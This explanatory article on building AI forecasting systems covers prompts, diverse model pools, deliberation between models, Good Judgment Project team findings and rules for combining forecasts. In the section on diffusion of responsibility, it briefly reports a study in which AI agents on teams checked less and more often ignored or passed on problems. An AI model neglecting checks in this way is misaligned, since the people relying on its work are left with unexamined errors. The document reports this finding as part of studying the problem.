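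Now suppose the three reports are news articles that all repeat one announcement. The right answer is still 33%, but a model that counts each article separately will reach 67%. The model also has to guess the ratios, and multiplying several bad guesses can produce a large error.

This explanation fits part of the evidence. Forecasts made with the Bayesian prompt were an average of 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the bare request, so the prompt made the models more confident without giving them new information. But the instruction to reason step by step also increased the distance, to 17.2 points, without making the forecasts less accurate. Metaculus (2026) reports that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse in both of its prompt studies, although it tested only a few such prompts.

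### An optimised prompt in live use

In June 2025, Wilson published the results of a program that automatically wrote and tested prompts. The bots using these prompts received news. The program scored each prompt by how well its forecasts would be expected to do if the Metaculus community's probabilities were correct. On the 230 test questions, answering 50% every time would score 0, and copying the community would score the maximum of 38.8.

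The gains were largest for the weakest model. GPT-4.1-nano's score rose from −6.4 with Metaculus's ordinary prompt to 11.7 with the better of the two prompts optimised for it, and GPT-4.1's rose from 15.0 to 21.5. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 20.3 to 18.1 and 16.3 with the two prompts optimised for it. The prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but made DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 worse. A builder who changes models therefore can't assume that the old prompt will still help.

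Metaculus then entered an optimised prompt in the live tournament of autumn 2025. Over about 350 questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.76 points with the optimised prompt and 4.71 with the ordinary one. Metaculus suggests several untested reasons for the lower score. The community forecasts used for scoring may have been out of date, or the practice questions may have been unlike the live ones. The optimiser also judged single forecasts, while the live bot combined several. A prompt could improve single forecasts just by making the model's answers less erratic, but averaging several answers removes most of that advantage.

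The two-point difference may also be luck. In spring 2026, GPT-4.1 with an optimised prompt came seventh among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran, slightly ahead of the standard version of the much newer GPT-5.2.

Asking models to improve their own prompts doesn't seem to help. In Kacholia's *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve on Forecasting*, nine models analysed their past forecasts and revised their instructions, but their forecasts did not get better. Changing the prompt can also make forecasts worse. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models given the same news articles did worse when asked to tell a story about the outcome than when asked directly.

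### Models, prompts and the rest of the program

Choosing a better model has usually made more difference than rewriting the prompt. In Metaculus's AI benchmarking tournament for the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus's standard template came first with OpenAI's o1 and 44th, second to last, with the older GPT-4o. But good design can help a weaker model do well. Metaculus's *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* describes a hobbyist's bot that came eighth using only GPT-4o and its smaller version.

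By autumn 2025, nearly all the developers Metaculus surveyed used leading models, and the top five elaborate bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points a question. According to Metaculus, a good program improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. Much of that advantage may come from searching, checking and combining forecasts rather than from prompts.

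Prompts are most clearly useful for preventing misunderstandings. Metaculus sometimes asks whether something will happen "before" a date without saying that earlier events don't count, and a bot may find an old event and answer Yes with near certainty. One spring entrant lost 90 points because the bot didn't assume that the event had not happened yet. Developers told Metaculus that another entrant's worst score came on a question of this kind and was nearly twice as bad as its next largest miss. One sentence in the prompt might have prevented either mistake. But if every member of a pool has the same faulty prompt, they will all make the same error.

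### What the surveys can tell a builder

Much of the advice on research and prompting comes from surveys of the people who enter Metaculus's tournaments. Metaculus reports that 39 developers replied in autumn 2025, 29 of them prize winners. *What AI forecasting strategy works best* analyzed 42 bots for the spring season. The table compares correlations with bots' scores in the two seasons.

| Feature of the bot | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
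|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Explicit calculation of base rates | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
| Hours of development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

None of the spring correlations was significant, and the change in the first row is less certain than it looks. With so few bots, the autumn correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65, and the spring one anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. The autumn survey also used total scores, which depend on how many questions a bot answered, while the spring survey used the average score per question. Developers who connect a second search service may also be more careful to make sure their bots never miss a question, so the autumn correlation may partly reflect the number of questions answered.

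The survey also overrepresents prize winners, because Metaculus requires them to complete it. In the spring, 62% of respondents had won a prize, compared with 28% of all participating developers. And a developer who reports using base rates may have used them badly.

Individual stories have the same weakness. One developer came 20th in autumn with a simple bot and about 63rd in spring, after adding wider searches, a blend with the community's forecast, new rules for combining answers and a rule against forecasting without enough research. With so many changes, we can't tell which one lowered the bot's rank. Metaculus's own bots give better evidence because Metaculus changes one setting at a time and keeps most of the others the same.

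### Ways to make the members differ

#### Repeated runs

A model's answers vary between runs because it generates each word partly at random. Averaging several runs removes that variation but not the model's consistent mistakes, as the tests on Fermi questions showed. Averaging is still cheap and useful, and several developers told Metaculus that making fewer forecasts per question to save money had backfired. In autumn, prize winners made about 28 model calls per question and the others made about 7, but most of the extra calls may have gone into research and checking. In spring, the correlation between calls and scores was only 0.20. Runs that each do their own search can differ more usefully, because they may find different facts.

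#### Personas

A builder can tell one copy of a model to act as an economist, another as a diplomat and a third as a sceptic. Their answers will sound different but draw on the same knowledge. Metaculus tried this with one informal bot and in one unpublished experiment on 30 questions, and found little or no improvement. Those tests were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Schoenegger and colleagues also found no effect from asking a model to act as a superforecaster, although they didn't test a pool of different personas.

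Developers have reported similar results. One started with 13 named roles, including a proponent, an opponent and several specialists, but later replaced them with two models because the roles added cost without adding much accuracy. Another concluded that "more diversity != more performance" after adding many systems to a bot and finding that almost all of them worked very badly. That developer also found that the bot's supposedly independent forecasters had all made the same silly assumption about how a question would resolve.

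#### Search sources

Giving the models different sources is more promising, since each model can then get facts that the others don't have. In autumn, prize winners used an average of 1.75 research sources, compared with 1.00 for the other respondents. Metaculus also ran bots with different search services over three seasons, and no service was consistently better than the rest.

The spring test used eleven bots, all built on DeepSeek-R1. The best, which used Perplexity's Sonar Pro, averaged 3.47 points a question, and one using AskNews averaged 3.23. Another did no research, and Metaculus reports that even its confidence interval overlapped with the AskNews bot's. A test that can't clearly separate news from no news is unlikely to detect a difference between two good news services. Search made a much larger difference for another bot, AIA Forecaster, whose Brier score was 3.6 times as bad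 without it in a live test.

The experiment also replaced one search service with another instead of combining them, so the main evidence for using several sources is still the surveys. Metaculus could test the idea with forecasts it already has, by pooling the forecasts of DeepSeek-R1 bots that used different services and comparing them with an equally large pool from runs that all used the same one.

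Some useful sources make members' forecasts more alike. In the spring survey, checking prediction markets or similar questions had the second-highest correlation with scores, at 0.34. But if every model sees the same market price, their forecasts will probably move towards it. A builder who wants independent forecasts could collect them first and add the price afterwards.

#### Different model families

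Models from different developers usually make somewhat less similar errors than models from one developer, but this hasn't produced a visible advantage in the surveys. In spring, bots that combined more than one model scored slightly lower than the rest, though the correlation of −0.10 is well within chance. Some of them may have added weaker models for variety. One entrant averaged three or four cheap models from different companies and found this better than using one expensive model. When the same entrant added an expensive model to the group, it used up the day's budget in about four questions, and the bot then answered 50% to everything else.

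The best-known example of choosing a model because it differs from the others is nostreambot's use of Grok. The bot came ninth in autumn 2025 and eleventh in spring 2026, the best result for an open-source entry in both seasons. It also uses Grok to search for news, so Grok may help both by finding extra information and by judging the evidence differently. It's impossible to tell from the bot's ranking how much either contributes without comparing it with a version that leaves Grok out.

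#### Specially trained models

A builder can also train a model to forecast. Mantic further trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by rewarding good forecasts. In a backtest on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0. This made it about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic's best pool combined the trained model with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

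Training on outcomes could change a model's mistakes because the reward depends on what happened rather than on what people usually write. This may be why the trained model's forecasts were relatively far from Gemini's. As of May 2026, however, Metaculus reported that Mantic had not used this pool in live competition. A backtest can also make the pool's members look better than they are if it was used to choose them.

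### Differences that help a pool

Adding random noise is an easy way to make forecasts differ, but it makes the pooled forecast less accurate. If a builder adds independent noise with variance v to each of k forecasts, the members' average Brier score gets worse by v and their spread grows by v(1 − 1/k). The pool's score is the members' average score minus their spread, so it gets worse by v/k. With three members and noise of about ten percentage points, v is 0.01. The spread grows by 0.0067, which looks like more diversity, but the pool's Brier score gets worse by 0.0033.

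Differences between models can improve the combined forecast in two ways. If the models make independent errors, those errors partly cancel in the average, so it helps to replace near-copies with dissimilar models that are equally accurate. If the models have different evidence, the group has more information than any one model. A persona or unusual prompt that only pushes the answer up or down provides neither independent errors nor new evidence.

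### One digest or three

You can't tell from the amount of disagreement which kind of difference a pool has. Suppose the question is whether railway workers will strike by the end of the month, and such disputes have led to a strike 20% of the time. The union has voted to strike, talks have broken down, and the railway has begun hiring replacement buses. Suppose also that these three pieces of news are independent and that each doubles the odds of a strike.

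In one set-up, all three models read the same digest, which mentions only the vote. They judge it slightly differently and answer 30%, 33% and 36%. In another set-up, each model reads a digest with a different piece of news. The three again answer 30%, 33% and 36%, but the three pieces of news together justify 67%.

| What the models read | Average forecast | Justified by all the news the group has seen |
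|---|---|---|
| The same digest, with one piece of news | 33% | 33% |
| Three digests, each with a different piece | 33% | 67% |
| The same digest, with all three pieces | about 67% | 67% |

Separate digests therefore don't help much here if the builder simply averages the answers. The average keeps the low base rate that all three models started from, but gives each piece of news only a third of its weight. The builder can restore that weight by showing every model all the news, letting the models exchange what they found, or using a combining rule that accounts for separate evidence.

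Giving all three models the same full digest has its own risks. If the report about the buses is false, it misleads all three, whereas with separate digests it misleads only one. The models may also overlook important facts in a long digest, and the program that writes it may omit a fact that none of them can then use.

If every model gets the same news digest, the builder can compare the models over many questions, because differences between their forecasts can't come from the news they were given. Running each model repeatedly would show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance. Comparing the models can't reveal whether the digest omits something important, so their agreement is no evidence that it is complete.

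The builder can test whether wider reading improves the pool by comparing a pool whose models read three different digests with one whose models all read the same digest. But if each model always gets its news from one source, the builder can't tell whether a model does well because of its judgment or its source. A better test is to give all three digests to each of the three models, which produces nine forecasts per question. The builder can then find the most useful digest by averaging accuracy across the models, and the best model by averaging accuracy across the digests. The builder should compare pools with the same number of forecasts, since a pool of nine may beat a pool of three by averaging out more noise.

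## Letting the forecasters discuss

In the railway example, discussion would give each model the two developments it had missed, letting it raise its forecast from about 33% to 67%. But the models could just as easily spread a false report or adopt the forecast of whichever model sounds most confident, which would make their errors more similar.

Discussion can make a pooled forecast worse by making the forecasters' errors more correlated. Suppose three forecasters each have an expected Brier score of 0.20 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated errors, their average has an expected score of 0.133. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.9 without making anyone more accurate, the average's score worsens to 0.187. Each member's score would have to improve to 0.143 to bring the average back to 0.133. So the pooled forecast may not improve even if every member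 forecasts better after a discussion.

### What GJP's teams gained

In its first year, the Good Judgment Project (GJP) randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to work in teams that discussed the questions online. Team members didn't have to agree, because each person entered a separate forecast. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) reports that most members used pseudonyms, no team had an appointed leader, and members could see how accurate their teammates had been on past questions. In Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, Mellers praises this kind of teamwork because it "protects dissent".

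The table gives average Brier scores from Mellers and colleagues, halved to put them on the ordinary scale, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. All the volunteers in the first five rows had probability training.

| Way of working | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Year 1, alone but shown others' forecasts | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.115 |
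| Year 1, in a team | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.095 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Year 2, in a superforecaster team | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Forecasters did better when they could see other people's forecasts, and better still when they could talk to each other. In the second year, the ordinary teams were barely ahead of forecasters working alone in the first week of a question, but by the last week their scores were a third lower (lower is better). This would make sense if much of the benefit came from sharing news, since a dozen people are more likely than one to notice a new development. Teamwork still helped after Mellers and colleagues controlled for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated it.

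Teamwork lowered individual members' Brier scores from 0.21 to 0.14 in the Good Judgment Project (GJP), according to the blog Entropic Thoughts, which summarises an analysis that split accuracy into bias, information and noise. The largest part of the gain, about 0.03, came from less noise. Averaging the members' forecasts would have removed some of that noise anyway, so these scores don't show how much teamwork improves a pooled forecast. But GJP also found that teams beat the simple average of people working alone.

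A reanalysis of the same data, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, disputes even the individual gains. It estimates each person's underlying ability from the pattern of their forecasts. After controlling for other variables, it found that the effects of teams and training on ability mostly shrank or disappeared, and in some cases reversed. How to interpret this result depends on which variables an analyst should control for. For example, team members answered fewer questions than people working alone, and may have skipped the ones they knew little about. If discussion taught them to do this, controlling for it hides a real effect of teamwork, although that habit would not help a system that must answer every question.

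### Which teams did well

The elite teams had the best scores by far, but they also had the best members. Horowitz and colleagues partly separated the effect of joining an elite team from the effect of individual skill. GJP invited people to an elite team if their first-year score passed a cutoff, and those just above the cutoff were hardly more skilled than those just below it. If those just above it did much better the following year than those just below it, the invitation is the likely reason.

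The invited forecasters did better by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035). Horowitz and colleagues attribute this to teamwork. However, the invitation also brought a flattering title and guaranteed training, while only some of those just below the cutoff received training, so the estimate reflects the combined effect of all three. The estimate is conservative because it counts people who declined the invitation as if they had accepted.

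The teams may have succeeded for four reasons: members shared facts, caught one another's mistakes, knew that others would see their scores, and worked harder. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, so effort probably mattered a good deal. Horowitz and colleagues could not separate the benefit of new facts from that of better reasoning about the same facts.

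One person dominated discussion less often in the elite teams, which were more accurate. In ordinary teams, the most active member wrote at least eight times as many explanations as the average member on about half the questions. In elite teams, the ratio was typically between three and six. Elite members also kept writing after their first explanation. Across all teams, accuracy rose with the share of members who commented on a question, until that share reached about 40%. In elite teams, forecasts were more accurate when the explanation both referred to teammates' work and added the writer's own analysis. These are all correlations, and accurate people may simply enjoy explaining themselves.

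#### Whom the group listens to

Discussion can help only if better arguments or better-informed people have more influence. In *Wise Teamwork* (2021), Ike Silver, Mellers and Tetlock asked people to estimate quantities such as the population of Madagascar. Participants answered alone, talked in small groups for two or three minutes, and answered again without having to agree. Silver told Knowledge at Wharton that groups improved only about 55% or 60% of the time but became more confident about 90% of the time.

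The groups that improved tended to be those whose more accurate members were also more confident. This mattered more than how confident the group was overall. People who can't tell who knows the answer tend to follow whoever sounds sure, which works well only if confidence and knowledge go together. *Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration* found that people judged their own competence more accurately after discussing unrelated problems in a group.

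Someone building a group of models could compare how sure each model sounded on past questions with how accurate it was. A model that sounds sure regardless of what it knows can make the other models' forecasts worse, even if its own are good on average.

### When opinions converge without improving

*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes three effects of letting people see one another's estimates. The estimates become less diverse but collectively no more accurate. The true value ends up near the edge of the range of estimates, or outside it. People also become more confident because they now agree.

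Suppose five forecasters start with answers between 20% and 70%, and the best available evidence justifies 65%. After seeing one another's numbers, they all answer between 35% and 45%. Their average has hardly moved, but a reader who mistakes the narrow range for certainty will now rule out 65%. A builder therefore shouldn't use agreement after a discussion to measure how reliable the forecast is.

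Many of the experiments that found such effects let people see other answers but not discuss them. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested discussion. At a public event, 5,180 people each answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again privately.

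The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Averaging 1,400 people removes nearly all the errors that differ from person to person, so the remaining error must have been mostly shared bias, which the conversations reduced. On the four questions that nobody discussed, second answers reduced the error by less than 3%, so the chance to think again doesn't explain the gain.

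Navajas and colleagues also tried to reproduce the groups' answers from the members' first answers, using seven simple rules such as taking the median or giving confident people more weight. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. In a smaller laboratory version, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their decisions.

Averaging the private second answers worked better overall than averaging the agreed answers. Answers within each group became more alike, but those of different groups moved further apart. Using the answers of one person from each of several groups gave 26% less error, on average, than using those of the same number of people from complete groups. Several small, separate discussions therefore preserved some of the variety that one large discussion could have destroyed.

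The crowd was large, but it answered only four questions. The paper's extremely small p-values, such as 10⁻⁴⁴, come partly from drawing many samples from the same crowd, and they can't show how well the result would hold on other questions. The four were also questions of fact, not forecasts. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed data from 2,885 people to try to explain why some studies find that social influence helps and others that it harms. They found that the result depends on both how much a few people dominate the exchange and how the first estimates are distributed.

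### One exchange between three models

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran the closest AI counterpart to GJP's team experiment. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus bot tournament, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Three models forecast each question separately, read all three forecasts and the reasons behind them, and then forecast again. Schneider and Schramm took the median forecast before and after this exchange.

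Each group contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of these models. The members either all received the same three short pieces of background information or received one piece each. The table gives the groups' log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better.

| Group | Before | After | Change | p |
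|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

An improvement of 0.020 means the group typically gave the true outcome about 2% more probability than before, for example 61.2% instead of 60%. This equals two points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale. The gain is small, but the difference between the best bot and the human Pros in the spring 2026 tournament was less than five points.

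The evidence for it is weak. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Multiplying the smallest p-value by four gives 0.068, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also didn't test directly whether different models gained more than copies did. A rough calculation from their published figures, treating the groups as independent, puts the difference at 2.5 standard errors when members had the same information and 1.1 when they had different information. The paper also gives the number of groups of copies as 606, but the reported statistics fit 202.

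Discussion should help most when members know different things, as in the railway example, and the experiment was partly designed to test this. But before any discussion, models given all three pieces of background information forecast no better, within the margin of error, than models given none. An AI model had written these pieces by condensing comments from the Metaculus website, and may have left out the useful details. Since the members had little of value to tell one another, the experiment could not show whether models can pool information through discussion.

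If the gain in mixed groups is real, it may therefore come from something other than new facts. One model may correct another that has misread the resolution rule or ignored a base rate. A copy of the same model is more likely to have made the same mistake and to leave it uncorrected on rereading. The gain may also come from the larger number of forecasts, because a group that discussed made six and the comparison group made three. Schneider and Schramm didn't include a pool of six separate forecasts for comparison.

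### Short conversations between small models

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, gave three small, cheap models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) something closer to a conversation. Each answered alone, then joined a chat with one model from each of the other two developers. The models wrote one short message each per round, in random order, for up to ten rounds, and tried to reach agreement. They saw another model's first answer only if that model mentioned it in the chat. In most tasks, each model then gave a private final answer.

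One task was to estimate the number of plastic disks in a jar from a photograph. The groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the averages of their members' first answers. Models that saw only the other members' numbers also improved, but by less. GJP found the same order in people. The members' final private answers were at least as accurate as the agreed ones for all 14 photographs. In another task, models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which had rejected half of them. Discussion again brought the ratings closer to the human decisions, but for 82 of the papers, the final private ratings were identical to the groups' agreed ratings.

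#### Forecasting the World Cup

The forecasting task covered 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup: the winner of each of the 12 first-round groups and of each of the 32 knockout matches. Every event had 12 separate forecasts and up to four agreed ones, all made before the round began. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues scored the probability given to the team that the prediction market Polymarket favoured. The figures they list for each event give these average Brier scores:

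| Forecast | 12 group winners | 32 knockout matches | All 44 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate forecasts | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Average after discussion | 0.162 | 0.181 | 0.176 |
| Polymarket | 0.170 | 0.163 | 0.165 |

Discussion improved the forecast for 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016). Most of the gain came from forecasts of the 12 group winners, with little change in the knockout matches. Discussion raised the favourite's probability in all 12 groups, and 11 of those favourites won. Favourites won 35 times over the whole tournament, although Polymarket's prices implied only about 30 wins, so anything that made the models more confident in favourites would have looked like an improvement. Adding 1.1 percentage points to every separate forecast, the average change that discussion produced, would have given nearly half of the gain.

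After discussion, the market still led the models by 0.011, which is more than the 0.008 the models had gained by discussing. Because this difference was not significant (p = 0.26), Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that the models performed on a par with the market, but a test with 44 events can easily miss a difference of this size. It is still impressive that the models came this close to the market, since they had no web search and their training data ended before the draw for the tournament.

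The paper also reports far smaller p-values, such as 2 × 10⁻⁸¹ for the World Cup. The researchers got these by repeatedly drawing random crowds from the same set of forecasts and comparing the crowds' scores. Drawing more crowds makes such a p-value smaller without adding any matches, so the p-value is almost no evidence of how the models would do at the next tournament. The researchers acknowledge that they could make any true difference look as significant as they liked by generating more answers, and they base their claims on comparisons between events, photographs or papers.

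#### Copies and experts

Discussion didn't significantly help groups of three copies, either in counting disks or in rating papers. The researchers tested copies on only 20 of the papers, too few to rule out a small gain in rating. They didn't test groups of copies on the World Cup. Still, the result matches that of Schneider and Schramm, who used larger models and a different kind of exchange.

In several tasks, one model alone was more accurate than the mixed group after discussion. The average of Gemini's separate answers beat the discussion both for the disks and for the World Cup, where Gemini did about as well as the market. In rating papers, Claude was better than the group, and Gemini was worse. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that discussion is useful because nobody could have known in advance which model would be best. That is true of a new kind of task, but a builder who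 has a hundred scored questions of the right kind can often find out which model is best, and should then test whether discussion with weaker models makes that model's forecasts less accurate.

The human groups in the auditorium diverged in their answers because each contained a different five people. A builder can run a hundred chats, but each will contain the same few models with the same habits, so the chats may produce much less variety than the human groups did.

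### Debate against voting

Computer scientists have studied a similar method, called multi-agent debate, mostly on mathematics and exam questions. In the version described in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), several identical models answer a question, then read all the answers and revise their own over a number of rounds. The majority answer after the last round becomes the group's answer.

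Much of the apparent benefit of debate comes from asking several times. *Debate or Vote* (2025) measured this by taking a majority vote of the first answers, without debate. Across seven tests, voting raised one small model's average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9% and another's from 62.0% to 72.4%. These increases accounted for most of the gain that people had credited to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) likewise found that debate only slightly beat voting on average, because the answers it corrected were largely offset by those it made wrong.

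Suppose three of five copies of a model have the right answer, and each copy then adopts one of the five answers at random. On average, three will still be right. Debate makes the copies more accurate only if a right answer is more persuasive than a wrong one. In mathematics it often is, because a reader can check a proof line by line. The copies can check less of a forecast. They can verify a date or a quotation, but not whether 30% is a better judgment than 40%.

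Models can also give in too easily. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites research in which debating models settled on a wrong answer under social pressure. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that we can't assume a small model will use arguments well. According to *Statistical Scouting*, earlier research found that debate helps most when the first answers are diverse and wrong in different ways. That fits the two deliberation studies, in which only mixed groups improved.

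For a forecasting system, the equivalent of a majority vote is a pool of separate forecasts that together use as much compute as the discussion. No published test seems to have compared discussion between forecasting models with such a pool.

### When everyone assumes that someone else has checked

In a team, each member may do less because others are there. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Experiments in the 1960s showed that people are slower to help in an emergency when there are other bystanders. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents working on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but giving one agent responsibility for safety did, as did having a coordinator publish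 a safety specification.

These were not forecasting tasks, but a similar problem can arise in forecasting groups. Each model may assume that another has read the resolution rule closely or opened the article they are all citing. If the first model to mention a false report sounds certain, five models may end up relying on a source that none of them has checked. GJP's teams had some protection because each member had a personal score that teammates could see. Telling a model that it will be scored may not have the same effect, so it's safer to assign the checks explicitly.

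### A protocol for discussion

The following protocol keeps the features that worked in both human and AI groups. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on live forecasting questions.

1. Have each model research the question and forecast it without seeing the others' work. Save the probability, the reasons and the sources. A builder who doesn't save the first forecasts can't find out later whether discussion helped.
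2. Put different models together in groups of three to five. Don't pay for a discussion between copies of one model unless they have found different facts, and test even that before relying on it.
3. Give every member the others' facts, sources and main reasons along with their forecasts. Have each one also state a reason why it might be wrong. Mellers suggested this to Knowledge at Wharton as a tip for human groups, together with hearing from every member.
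4. Make one member responsible for checking the resolution rule and another for checking that the cited sources support the facts that matter most.
5. Have each model revise privately. Tell it that it may keep its first answer, and ask it to name the fact or argument behind any change. If the only reason is that the others disagreed, keep the first forecast.
6. Pool the private revised forecasts without forcing the group to agree. If members have already shared their evidence, there is less reason to extremize the result.
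7. On the same questions, compare this pool with the pool of first forecasts, with a pool of separate forecasts that cost as much to produce, and with the best model alone.

The last step needs a lot of data. A builder needs about 270 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.020 improvement in log loss from discussion, if the effect varies between questions as much as it did in Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups with the same information. The effect varied twice as much when the models had different information, and the same test would then take about 1,100 questions.

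## Combining the forecasts into one probability

The system has to combine the models' forecasts into one probability, whether or not the models have discussed the question. The simplest rules need no past data. Other rules use past questions to set each model's weight, and some systems have another model read all the reasoning and choose the final probability.

### Four simple rules

Suppose three models answer 60%, 70% and 90%.

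The arithmetic mean of the three models' forecasts is 73.3%. It would be the right answer if one of the models had the correct probability and each was equally likely to be that model. The spread identity also guarantees that the mean's Brier score is never worse than the members' average score, a guarantee that no other rule here has.

The median, or middle forecast, is 70%. Using the median assumes that most of the models are roughly right and that it doesn't matter how far away the others are.

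The three forecasts have log-odds of 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20, which average 1.15, or a probability of 76.0%. Averaging log-odds treats the forecasts as noisy readings of the same evidence, with noise of similar size on the log-odds scale. On that scale, moving from 98% to 99% is as large a step as moving from 50% to 67%. If the models had entirely separate evidence and had all started from 50%, the right rule would be to add their log-odds, which gives 96.9%.

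A weighted mean counts some forecasts more than others. If the third model gets double weight because of its record, the result is 77.5%. This rule assumes that models with better records will also be more accurate on new questions.

The rules' results differ most when one forecast is far from the rest. In the table, the first two forecasts stay at 60% and 70% while the third changes.

| Third forecast | Mean | Median | Mean of log-odds | Weighted mean |
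|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73.3% | 70% | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 76.3% | 70% | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| 99.9% | 76.6% | 70% | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| 1% | 43.7% | 60% | 24.7% | 33.0% |

A single overconfident model can dominate the mean of the log-odds. If one model's forecast is 100%, its log-odds are infinite, so the combined forecast is also 100%, even if all the others are near 0%. A builder who uses this rule should first limit every forecast to a range such as 1% to 99%.

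Extreme forecasts affect the median less than the mean, and how much this helps depends on the crowd. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on human forecasts from ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. For members of the public, about 49 per question, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159. For superforecasters, about eight per question, the median scored 0.111 and the mean 0.112. Ungar and colleagues explain that errors around a high probability are lopsided. If the right answer is 90%, nobody can be more than ten points too high, but some people can be eighty points too low, and their errors pull the mean down.

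With any of these rules, a builder should combine each model's repeated runs before combining the models. If one model answers 80% in three runs and another answers 50% in its only run, the mean of the four runs is 72.5%, but the mean of the two models' forecasts is 65%. The extra runs reduce the noise in the first model's forecast, but they don't justify giving it three times the weight.

### How GJP weighted its forecasters

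In its first year, the Good Judgment Project (GJP) tried weighting people's forecasts by their scores on tests of intelligence, personality and political knowledge. Ungar and colleagues found that this helped less than discounting old forecasts. In most of their tests, the best discount cut a forecast's weight by nearly two thirds every couple of days. Asking people how expert they felt on a question helped little, because they were poor at judging how much they knew compared with everyone else.

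By the fourth year, GJP gave much more weight to people with good records. For ordinary teams, its formula used only the most recent 20% of the forecasts on each question, and the most accurate person counted about 16 times as much as a person of median accuracy (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, *Crowd prediction systems*, 2024). For elite teams, the formula kept 73% of the forecasts, and the most accurate person counted 13 times as much as the median one. People also gained weight by updating often and spending more time on the website. The researchers fitted all these settings on earlier years and then extremized the combined forecast. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities did not change the accuracy of the final formula.

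Such steep weights are reasonable in a crowd of 430, where even the top forecaster has only a small share of the total weight. In a pool of five models, giving one a weight of 16 and the others a weight of 1 each would give that model 80% of the total. The pool would then cancel independent noise only about as well as 1.5 equally weighted models. GJP also needed to discount old forecasts because its volunteers updated on different days, whereas a builder can run every model again.

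### Polls against markets

A prediction market is another way to combine opinions, since each trade moves the price towards what the trader believes. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) compared GJP's markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and a formula combines them. Over two years, more than 2,400 people, each randomly assigned to trade or answer polls, forecast 261 events. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the analysis left out the superforecasters.

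The market price was more accurate than the simple average of the polls in both years. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave less weight to older forecasts and more to people with better past performance, then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long questions. Because the winning polls had both teamwork and a better formula, this comparison doesn't show how much the formula contributed.

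Atanasov and colleagues repeated the comparison on 136 questions in GJP's fourth year and added crowds of elite forecasters. The table gives the Brier scores, halved to fit the usual 0-to-1 scale.

| Crowd | Polls, plain mean | Polls, full formula | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters (430 in polls, 404 in the market) | 0.114 | 0.102 | 0.108 |
| Elite forecasters (139 in polls, 122 in the market) | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.087 |

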